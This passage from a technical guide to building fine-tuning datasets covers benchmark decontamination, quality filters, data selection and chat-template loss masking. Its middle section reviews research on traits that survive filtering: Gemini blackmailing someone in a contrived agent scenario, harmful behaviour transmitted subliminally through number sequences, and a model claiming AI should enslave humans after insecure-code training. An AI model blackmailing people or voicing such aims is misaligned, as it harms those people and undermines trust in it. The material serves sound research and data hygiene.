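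For each test item, they sampled about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases and searched for them in the full text of every training conversation, including the tool outputs. They removed an example if at least half of any one item's phrases appeared in it. A single match could be a stock phrase such as the opening of a geometry problem, but ten matches out of 20 are hard to explain by chance. They ran this search for ten benchmarks and removed 3,529 examples:

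| Benchmark | Examples removed |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 3,321 |
| IFBench (checkable instructions) | 130 |
| HLE-Verified (expert exam questions) | 57 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 21 |
| Six others | 0 |

All 3,321 Terminal-Bench matches came from one synthetic dataset of command-line tasks. Its generator had probably started from the benchmark's tasks. When this happens, a team should consider dropping the whole dataset or inspecting it closely, because the search would miss reworded tasks from the same generator.

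The researchers used some judgement to arrive at the six zeros. The search also returned 11,874 candidates for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. They traced this suspiciously high count to generic code for running tests, which appeared in a single benchmark task, and kept all the examples. An automatic rule would have deleted more than three times as many harmless examples as the search removed in total.

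Mathematics and science questions leak most easily, so for AIME, GPQA and another competition the researchers searched for every eight-word phrase instead of a sample. They found 26 matching pairs of a training example and a test question, 25 of them from AIME 2024. They also used embeddings to retrieve similar training examples and read the closest ones, which confirmed 42 more pairs. The 68 pairs involved only 58 training examples, but the researchers also removed all the borderline cases, for 658 examples in all. That brought the total removed to 4,187, or 0.05% of the dataset. Most of the confirmed leaks were from AIME 2024, so they do little to explain Rufus-Air's high scores on the 2025 and 2026 exams. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some leakage may remain.

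Other projects use different search settings. The Beam developers tested several and chose 13-token sequences, removing a document if it contained 30% of a test item's sequences. They also searched for their own validation data, which is sensible. In *MiST* (2026), a cybersecurity project, decontamination removed 3.78% of the data. Most of the removed data was synthetic text that cited the same public vulnerability identifiers as the benchmark, so a high removal rate can reflect a shared topic more than leaked questions. The project's software saves a report for every run with examples of the matches, so that someone can check them.

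### Paraphrases and translations

*K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, states that its search for shared eight-word phrases will miss paraphrased and translated test questions. A French translation, for example, shares almost no eight-word phrases with the English original. Of the 197,149 matches removed, about 172,000 were nearly exact copies. Because such a search is good at finding exact copies, this doesn't mean that most contamination is exact.

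Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked in Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates that these searches miss. A semantic duplicate is an example whose solution would also solve a test question. Using embeddings and a judge model, they found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the Codeforces programming competitions. They then applied several developers' published decontamination methods to these duplicates. No single method removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

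The MBPP figure is less worrying than it seems. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of code will contain. Training on MBPP duplicates also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have learned some programming from them.

In a second, more worrying experiment, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 clean SFT examples with rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. After ten epochs, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the benchmark than versions trained on the clean data. For one of the three, part of the gap arose because the version trained on clean data got worse. Still, training on examples modelled on a benchmark can evidently raise a model's score even on questions that nobody copied.

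Better detection is possible. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes a pipeline that reduces each example to its problem statement, shortlists possible leaks by word overlap and embeddings, and uses a judge model to decide which are real. The developers tested it on more than 10,000 altered test questions, including paraphrases and translations, mixed with a similar number of harmless questions on the same topics. It caught 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions, with one false alarm. On the real data, it removed 14,793 SFT examples. These catch rates are not comparable with the 6.5% above, because the altered questions were all derived from test items, while many of Spiesberger and colleagues' duplicates were independently written problems with the same solution. The method is affordable for a small team because the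 judge model runs only on the shortlist.

### Quality scores and accidental removals

Quality filters use either fixed rules, such as a list of overused phrases, or a judge model's grades. AlpaGasus, which made the judge approach popular in 2023, used ChatGPT to grade Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Training on the best 9,000 or so produced a better model than training on the full set. DEITA, from the same year, combined scores for quality and complexity with a check for variety and needed only about 6,000 examples. These results date from a time when public datasets contained many bad answers from weak teachers. Filtering helps less on data that a strong teacher wrote and a checker has already tested.

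It can also do harm. A judge that rewards detail will give "Dodoma." a low grade, and one that rewards helpfulness will mark down a correct refusal. Judges may also be less reliable in languages they know poorly. None of this is visible in the total, so the team should count each kind of example before and after the filter. Here is an invented result for the 60,000 pairs:

| Group (some overlap) | Before | After | Kept |
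|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 60,000 | 48,000 | 80% |
| English | 54,000 | 44,820 | 83% |
| Other languages | 6,000 | 3,180 | 53% |
| Swahili | 1,200 | 420 | 35% |
| Responses under 20 tokens | 6,000 | 2,400 | 40% |
| Refusals | 1,500 | 150 | 10% |

A model trained on the filtered data would see few short answers and almost no refusals, even though losing a fifth of the data overall seems reasonable. The remedy is to read a sample of the removed examples in each group with a low retention rate, then set a separate threshold for that group or exempt it. Some teams remove refusals on purpose. The LFM2 pipeline filters them out, which reduces needless refusals but means the model must learn justified ones from other data.

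Jais 3's list of offensive words also matched parts of ordinary Arabic words, including the word for "customer". Correcting the list recovered 76.4% of the dialect documents it had removed. Decontamination can also remove good examples by mistake. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a Swiss family of open models, lists removals for every SFT source. One multilingual source lost 60,367 of 346,751 examples (17.4%), while another lost 0.02%. Most of the matches in the first source were false positives, which the Apertus developers call common for multilingual data.

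### Difficulty, diversity and similarity to a target

The remaining methods choose among examples that are already acceptable. They matter most when the pool is much larger than the training budget.

Difficulty scores rest on the idea that a model learns little from what it can already do. The best known for instruction data, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), compares the model's loss on the response with and without the instruction:

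$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y)=\frac{L(y\mid x)}{L(y)}$$

where both losses are averages per response token. If the loss is 2.0 without the instruction and 1.2 with it, the ratio is 0.6, so the instruction helps the model a lot in predicting the response. A ratio of 0.95 means that it barely helps, and the method treats such examples as difficult and worth training on. A ratio above 1 suggests that the response doesn't fit the instruction, so the method discards the example. The weakness is that an answer to the wrong question can also score 0.95.

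Diversity sampling ignores difficulty. The software groups the examples by their embeddings and takes some from every group. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, compared the two ideas with random selection on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, using OLMo 2 7B as the base model. A selection of their scores:

| Selection | BBH (reasoning), 1% of data | BBH, 25% | HumanEval (programming), 1% | HumanEval, 25% |
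|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 11.5 | 48.3 | 6.5 | 31.4 |
| Random | 47.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| One per cluster | 48.6 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 40.2 |
| All 50,000 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

Training on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity gave very poor results, which fits Harada and colleagues' finding that low-perplexity datasets tend to help more. Sampling one example per cluster did about as well as random selection or better in this table, but at 5% of the data random selection beat it on HumanEval by 36.5 to 31.8, so the advantage isn't consistent. No subset came close to the full data on programming. Pandia and colleagues point out that most difficulty scores require training on the full dataset first, which uses the compute that selecting a subset was meant to save.

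Targeted selection starts from a few examples of the target task, called the query set, and looks for similar training examples. Similarity can be measured with embeddings or gradients. LESS, a gradient method from 2024, trains a small add-on to the model on a random sample of the data and saves several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it calculates how training on a candidate would move the weights and how they would have to move to reduce the loss on a query example. Candidates score high when the two directions agree. The LESS paper reports that training on the highest-scoring 5% of the data often beat training on the whole dataset.

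### The comparison with random selection

LESS and competing methods differed in so many details that it was unclear which part produced the gains. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) separated the similarity measure from the rule that uses it to pick examples. They chose subsets of 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each subset and tested the resulting models on five tasks. The query sets had 8 to 81 examples. They repeated each run with three seeds and compared it with three random subsets of the same size.

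Their first result supports LESS. They sorted the pool into ten bands by distance from the query set and trained on 500 examples from each band. Greater distance reliably meant a higher loss on the query examples only with LESS. But a lower loss did not always mean a better model. The closest band according to a simple text embedding gave better task scores than the closest band according to LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. This weakens the evidence from studies that measure success by loss alone, such as *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), which reports lower loss than random selection with 8,192 examples.

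Across the range of subset sizes, LESS was best on BBH, MMLU-Pro (a hard knowledge test) and TyDiQA (a multilingual question-answering test). Embeddings from the model itself were best on GSM8K. Random selection usually did worse with small subsets but caught up as they grew, and it often matched or beat many of the popular methods. Results also depended on the rule for choosing examples once they were scored. Taking the best match for each query example in turn worked well for small subsets. The rule from the original LESS paper, which takes the highest scores overall, did worst on three of the five tasks. That rule may fill the subset with neighbours of a few query examples.

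The ranking also changed with the data. When the researchers repeated the tests with five models and 200,000 examples from Olmo 3's newer SFT data, the embedding methods matched or beat LESS on three tasks. No picking rule was consistently best, and random selection was again competitive for larger subsets. In some cases, such as Qwen3 4B on MMLU-Pro, the untuned base model beat every fine-tuned version, regardless of how the examples were chosen.

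Other evidence favors selection. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared its method with random selection and several others, choosing 10,000 examples from each of three pools for two base models. Its method had the best average every time. The largest gains came on the noisier pools, where it also beat training on all the data, by 4.9 points in one case. Selection may help there largely by removing bad examples. The choice of test model and data also matters, and *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) still compared its method with IFD, AlpaGasus and DEITA on Llama 2 and the Alpaca data.

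For the illustrative 60,000 pairs, it is probably best to train on every pair that passes the filters, because the run is cheap. For a pilot of 5,000, random selection within each source or one example per cluster is a good default. Gradient methods are worth trying when the target is one narrow task and the selected set will have at most a few thousand examples. The team should also train on two or three random subsets of the same size, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the selection helped.

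## Unwanted behaviour that filtering does not remove

Ordinary filters check demonstrations one at a time, so they catch only faults visible in a single example. A model can still learn unwanted behaviour from thousands of responses that would each pass inspection. This is a serious problem if SFT largely determines how the finished model behaves, as it may in Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal research update from June 2026, compared the production versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with versions trained only with pretraining and SFT.

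The tests covered refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, choices in ethical dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. Judge models also searched the responses to 50,000 real user prompts for unwanted behaviour. The SFT-only and production models scored about the same throughout, which surprised the researchers. They warn against extending the result to other model families and say it may change in future Gemini versions. The comparison leaves out the base models, so it can't separate the effects of SFT and pretraining. One reader of the post suggested that Google's safety training by reinforcement learning might be weak, which would also produce similar scores.

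### Replacing responses and dropping prompts

Deleting the training responses that show a bad behaviour often doesn't remove it from the model. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, from the same month, examines why by studying three traits of Gemini after SFT. The model expresses negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. When it summarises documents dated 2026, it sometimes expresses doubt that the year is 2026. In a highly contrived scenario that gives an AI agent the opportunity to blackmail someone, it often does so.

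To find the source of these traits, the researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, whose finished model lacks the traits. They used four sets of responses to these prompts: the original Olmo responses, which came from the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with all three new teachers but not with the original Olmo responses. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

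The most useful result came from mixing two sets of responses. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, the Gemini or the Olmo response mentioned a date. The researchers varied what happened to those prompts:

| The 734 prompts with dates | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | Olmo responses | Yes |
| Olmo responses | Gemini responses | No |
| Dropped | Gemini responses | Yes |
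| Dropped | Olmo responses | No |

Removing the 734 date-related prompts had almost no effect on the trait, but replacing Gemini's responses to them with another teacher's eliminated it. The same happened with blackmail when the 540 prompts where a response involved roleplay were treated in these two ways. This is probably because deletion leaves the model with no guidance on dates, so it infers how to handle them from the remaining Gemini responses, while replacement gives it 734 examples of handling dates normally.

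Blackmail was also easier to bring back than date confusion. Using Gemini's responses on 89 safety-related prompts, under 1% of the data, increased it. Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's responses noticed the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often than the other versions, and when it did notice, it was the least likely to act on it. Limited ability therefore seems unlikely to explain its result, though it probably explains the finished Olmo model's low score, since that model almost never notices the opportunity.

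### Competing explanations

DeepMind's researchers list seven possible reasons why filters fail, which fall into five groups:

| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence from the Gemini experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases of the trait get past the filter | A more sensitive filter removes the trait | Still possible |
| Unrelated text carries the trait (subliminal learning) | The trait passes through data with no connection to it, mainly between models with the same starting weights | Teacher and student had different starting weights |
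| The data implies a whole character, or persona, that has the trait | Many unrelated subsets of the data each produce the trait | Fits blackmail, but the three traits did not move together |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, or are odd in themselves | Changing the prompts matters and changing the teacher doesn't | Fits negative emotion |
| Pretraining fixed the trait | It survives every change of prompts and teacher | Ruled out for blackmail and date confusion |

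Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found the same problem with an open model. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that became more common, such as using bold text, arguing both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by probable influence, using either a judge model or one of several methods based on the network's internal activity or gradients. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. Except for refusals, removing the top-ranked examples generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples tell someone that their feelings are valid, yet after the top 10% were removed, the model still said this as often. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data left bold text as common as before.

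Most of the behaviours also appeared after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo had already learned them in mid-training, a late part of pretraining that includes instructions and worked reasoning, and that almost any SFT data brings them out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint before mid-training, as this explanation predicts. However, their fine-tuned models gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, against 98% for the published model, so the results may be different after a full training run.

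### Subliminal learning

A model can pick up another model's traits through hidden signals in its training data. This is the strangest of the five explanations, but it has the clearest experiments behind it. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises work that Cloud and colleagues first released in 2025. They prompted one copy of GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls, for example, and had it produce only numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy, the student, on these numbers. Students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. A teacher that gave harmful answers also passed this behaviour on to its students, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

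The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and a simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' mathematical argument shows why. Let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The overlap of this change with the teacher's own change is

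$$\delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\delta)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

So imitating the teacher on any input, including lists of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it. If the two models start from different weights, $J\delta$ doesn't describe the difference between them and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument doesn't fully cover the owl experiment, in which the teacher got its preference from a prompt and its weights never changed.

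Later experiments mostly agree that sharing a starting model matters, but not that it is strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tested number sequences between OLMo and Qwen models in both directions and found no transfer, as its 2026 report states for cats, dogs and tigers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer between small models that differed in several ways. They counted the runs in which the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did:

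| Teacher and student (Pythia, 160 million weights) | Share of runs above every control | Median increase in those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

This slightly weakens DeepMind's argument against subliminal learning in Gemini, which is based on the different starting weights. But such a small effect would hardly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses passed on two traits so clearly.

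Subliminal learning can transfer skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student from the same model got better at counting letters when trained on those answers. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

The training method also affects how strongly the teacher's trait transfers to the student. LoRA, a less resource-intensive alternative to updating all the weights (full fine-tuning), freezes them and learns a small correction, whose rank sets how many directions it can use. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) tuned the learning rate separately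 for each rank and found that transfer declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. More distinct examples strengthened the effect, and full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them than rank-2 LoRA. Full fine-tuning is therefore safer on small datasets but may not be on large ones.

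Number sequences are an unusual kind of SFT data. Feng and colleagues also studied phantom transfer, in which a teacher with a hidden preference answers ordinary Alpaca instructions. A filter removes every answer that seems to refer to the preference, but the student still picks it up, sometimes even when the two models come from different families. Follow-up research found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and judge models can often spot. At least part of the effect therefore comes from answers that express the preference mildly enough to pass the filter, which is the first explanation in DeepMind's list.

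Subliminal transfer is most relevant to a team building an assistant when the team trains on outputs from its own models. If last year's assistant answers the prompts for a new run on the same base model, teacher and student share their starting weights. A fault in the old assistant could then pass to the new one even if the team checks the old assistant's answers thoroughly.

### Emergent misalignment

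Unlike subliminal learning, where the data looks harmless, emergent misalignment starts with data that is visibly bad in one narrow way and spreads to unrelated behaviour. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) describes the original study by Betley and colleagues, which first appeared in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not occur with secure code, or with insecure code presented as educational. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself.

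Replications have found the effect in many models, but its size varies widely. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause it and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour on topics outside the training data. They measured the increase in bad behaviour as a fraction of the largest possible increase. This fraction averaged 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size did not predict the score, and the two newest models scored lowest. Qwen's near-zero result may be misleading, since LoRA changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general ability, which could account for part of its high score.

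The result also depends on which questions are asked. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to eight questions from the original study, although one of the other tests showed more discrimination.

Two other results give reason for caution about small rates of misaligned answers. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.9%) were misaligned after training on harmless aesthetic preferences, similar to the 4% that another group reported after training on deliberately bad code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to minor properties of the data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

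Most of these experiments began with finished assistants, whose existing good behaviour could be damaged by further training. They are weaker evidence about base models, where a small bad source would also be mixed with tens of thousands of good examples. Filtering works fairly well here too. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A judge model found 97.3% of the bad examples, and removing the examples it ranked highest reduced the rate to zero. Removing the same number at random only reduced it to 13.9%. The judge succeeded because the cause was concentrated in one recognisable source, unlike the causes of bold text or sympathetic phrases.

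### A teacher's censorship that did not transfer

A student model does not always inherit its teacher's traits. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) tested whether political censorship carries over. They work at CTGT, which markets AI to the finance industry and released its own models alongside the results. In July 2026 they trained GPT-OSS-120B, an American open model, on financial reasoning from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

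They then asked each model about 76 politically sensitive Chinese topics and a matched foreign topic for each one. The famine of the Great Leap Forward, for instance, had the Soviet famine in Ukraine as its control. This separates avoidance of Chinese topics from avoidance of hard topics in general. Four judge models from different American companies scored the answers for censorship from 0 to 100:

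| Model | Chinese topics | Matched topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on DeepSeek's responses | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on its own corrected responses | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |

The design is good, and the researchers published the prompts and evaluation code, so others can check the result despite CTGT's commercial interest. But the case was an easy one, because the student came from a different model family and already had settled ways of answering political questions, which financial problems rarely touch on. The result is therefore little evidence of how a base model would behave if it learned to chat from DeepSeek's answers to general prompts. Two weeks later, *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* (Staunstrup, 2026), in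 the Swedish outlet Realtid, reported on other research suggesting that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit part of that model's silence on sensitive topics.

A better test would be to remove every prompt related to China from a broad set, train a base model on DeepSeek's answers to the rest, and then repeat the run from the same base model with another teacher. If censorship appeared only with DeepSeek, some of it must have passed through unrelated answers, as date confusion did in Gemini.

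### Facts the base model does not know

Factually correct demonstrations can also teach a model to make up answers. Suppose a demonstration correctly gives the year in which a village school opened, but the base model's training data didn't include that fact or anything from which to infer it. Besides memorising the year, the model may learn to state a specific year whenever someone asks for one. Accuracy filters and human checkers will both accept this example because the year is correct.

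Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this with short factual questions and the base model PaLM 2. They asked the base model each question repeatedly, with varying examples in the prompt, to find out which answers it already knew. They then fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes on facts it had known. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage. The best training examples overall were facts that the base model got right only some of the time.

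Newer tests have produced similar results. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model tends to answer unfamiliar questions the way its training examples answered questions that were unfamiliar to the base model. If those examples admit ignorance, the model is more likely to do so too. Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama models on factual questions, and the models trained on 1,920 examples scored up to 14% worse than those trained on 240. The size of the effect in long conversations is less certain because most of this evidence comes from short answers, although Kang and colleagues also studied longer texts such as biographies and plot summaries.

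A team can run Gekhman and colleagues' check on its own data. If 6,000 of the 60,000 illustrative pairs ask for a fact, ten attempts at each means 60,000 short generations, which takes little compute. Where the base model never gets the answer, the team can drop the pair, change the response to admit uncertainty, or put a passage containing the fact in the prompt so that the model learns to read the answer from it. The last option is worth considering for any data that went through a correction step. When a rewriting model corrects an answer using a Wikipedia passage and the prompt leaves the passage out, the corrected answer may contain more facts the base model doesn't know than the draft did.

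### Choosing a teacher by trial

For inherited traits, DeepMind's experiments suggest keeping the prompts and using a different teacher model to generate the responses. If 7.3% of the 60,000 pairs mention dates, as in the Gemini experiment, the team would need about 4,400 new responses. Generating these from scratch is probably safer than editing the old ones, because removing a visible symptom can have little effect, as the failure to reduce bold text shows. The team should first test the new teacher for the trait, because students' scores in the Gemini experiments broadly followed their teachers', although students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

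*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) warns that changing the teacher to a different model can damage the student's abilities, and reduces the damage by mixing in harmless outputs from the student itself. Those outputs should come from a version of the student without the unwanted trait, because a model's own outputs are also the kind of data most likely to transmit the trait.

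Nobody can yet predict which traits a dataset will pass on, so the team has to compare teachers by training on their responses. In a useful trial, the team trains one copy of the base model on each teacher's responses to the same 5,000 to 10,000 prompts, then tests every copy for the traits that matter. If one teacher causes a problem, the team can replace its responses on one group of prompts at a time in further runs.

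The system prompt, training method and amount of data can all affect the results of these trials. Nief and colleagues used a standard system prompt while training student models on numbers from a teacher model that loved wolves. At one LoRA rank, the students mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% without it, close to the 8.9% of a model without this training. The team should therefore test with the system prompts it will use in practice, and with others. Each trial should also use the same training method as the final run, because a LoRA trial could show a trait that full fine-tuning would not. A small trial could also miss a trait that appears with more data.

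In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a judge model removed only one of 1,200 agent sessions, and the measured transfer in one student rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. A difference of that size between two single runs could easily be chance, so the team should train at least three copies of the student per teacher before attributing unwanted behaviour to that teacher.

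## Turning conversations into tokens and choosing which ones to train on

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that chat models, like base models, continue a sequence of tokens. A language model has no separate input for who is speaking. To train on a conversation, software has to turn the list of messages into one string that marks each speaker, split the string into tokens, and select which tokens count in the loss.

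### One conversation, from messages to targets

Suppose a demonstration has four messages. The user asks "What is the capital of Tanzania?", the assistant answers "Dodoma.", the user asks "And of Kenya?" and the assistant answers "Nairobi." The chat template, usually a small program stored with the tokeniser, wraps each message in the same way and joins them into a single string. A common template writes a start-of-turn token, the name of the role, a line break, the text, an end-of-turn token and another line break. If every word, punctuation mark and line break is one token, the tokeniser turns this string into 35 tokens.

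The loss mask gives each token a 1 if the model should learn to produce it and a 0 otherwise. Here the ones go to the two answers and the end-of-turn tokens that close them. Because the model predicts each token from the earlier ones, the training software compares the output at position 15 with the token at position 16, and so on:

| Position | Input | Mask of input | Target (the next token) | Counts in the loss |
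|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Start-of-turn token, "user", line break | 0 | "user", line break, "What" | No |
| 4–10 | "What is the capital of Tanzania?" | 0 | The rest of the question, end-of-turn token | No |
| 11–14 | End-of-turn token, line break, start-of-turn token, "assistant" | 0 | Line break, start-of-turn token, "assistant", line break | No |
| 15 | Line break | 0 | "Dodoma" | Yes |
| 16 | "Dodoma" | 1 | Full stop | Yes |
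| 17 | Full stop | 1 | End-of-turn token | Yes |
| 18 | End-of-turn token | 1 | Line break | No |
| 19–30 | Line break, the second question with its markers, start-of-turn token, "assistant" | 0 | The same tokens, one position on | No |
| 31 | Line break | 0 | "Nairobi" | Yes |
| 32–33 | "Nairobi", full stop | 1 | Full stop, end-of-turn token | Yes |
| 34 | End-of-turn token | 1 | Line break | No |
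| 35 | Line break | 0 | None | No |

Only six of the 34 predictions count toward the loss. The other 29 tokens stay in the input, and the model uses them to predict the answers. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* describes how the company's widely used training library, TRL, shifts the targets by one position and marks those that don't count with the number −100. If a team's own code shifts the targets as well, the model learns to predict the token after next. The loss then stays unusually high and the output skips words.

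In use, the serving software stops the string at position 15, after the assistant header, and the model writes from there until it produces an end-of-turn token. Raschka explains in *why prompt templates matter* that if training puts either boundary in the wrong place, the model may write a header that the application was going to insert, or carry on into another user turn. Where to begin the mask is partly a matter of taste. The worked example in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, an account of how the company trained its 3-billion-weight model SmolLM3, also includes the assistant header in the loss. This does little harm as long as the serving software always supplies the header.

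### Special tokens and frozen embeddings

The start-of-turn and end-of-turn markers are special tokens, single vocabulary entries that the tokeniser should never produce from ordinary text. Like every token, each marker has an input embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents it in the model's input, and an output vector, which the model uses to calculate its score as a possible next token. Some models use the same numbers for both.

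Developers often reserve vocabulary entries for such markers before pretraining. If the pretraining text contains no formatted conversations, these tokens never occur in it, and their input embeddings stay close to their random starting values. Their output vectors do change, but only in ways that make the tokens less likely, since they are never the correct next token. Some base models, including some Qwen models, already come with a chat template. A team that borrows a template from another model may have to add the template's special tokens to the vocabulary and new rows to the embedding tables.

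Full fine-tuning trains these vectors along with everything else. In the illustrative dataset, each marker appears about 120,000 times per epoch, which should be plenty. LoRA, however, usually leaves the embedding tables frozen. The score of token $k$ is

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h$$

where $w_k$ is its output vector and $h$ is the model's internal state at that position. LoRA can change $h$ but not $w_k$. If two reserved tokens have identical vectors, their scores are equal for every possible $h$, so no amount of training will make the model prefer the end-of-turn token to the other one. If the vectors are merely random, LoRA can learn to steer $h$ towards the right one, though probably less reliably. The input side has the same limitation, because a model can't distinguish two markers with identical embeddings.

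A model with this fault may give answers that don't stop or that contain stray reserved tokens. The team can check for it by comparing the markers' vectors with one another and with those of ordinary tokens. One remedy is to train the markers' rows alongside the adapter and save them with it. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, two markers have only 16,384 weights across the input and output tables, compared with about 1.05 billion in the full tables. The other remedy is to build the template from tokens the base model already knows, such as its end-of-text token and ordinary words for the roles.

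### Four ways to set the mask

The loss from the first section becomes, for a whole conversation of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$,

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is the weight of each token. The usual choices give these results in the two-turn example:

| Choice | Predictions that count | Where it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | All 34 | Text with no division into prompt and response |
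| Every response | 6 | Most assistants |
| Last response only | 3 | Conversations whose earlier answers are not worth imitating |
| Prompts at reduced weight | 6 in full, 11 question tokens at a fraction | Long prompts with very short answers |

Training on every response in a conversation takes no more compute than training on only the last, since each answer depends only on the text before it and one pass covers them all. Manning describes both options, as well as splitting a long conversation into several examples. With the last-response mask, a ten-turn conversation needs ten examples to cover every answer, so the model processes 55 turns of text instead of ten if all turns are equally long. The mask still suits data in which only the final answer is a good demonstration. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), which studies dialogue between assigned characters, uses it so that biographies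 and earlier conversation serve only as context.

The default settings can easily produce the wrong mask. When the data is a list of messages, TRL computes the loss on every token unless the user turns on a setting that limits it to assistant messages. When the same data is split into prompts and completions, TRL computes the loss only on the completions. A team that changes the data format could therefore change the training objective without noticing.

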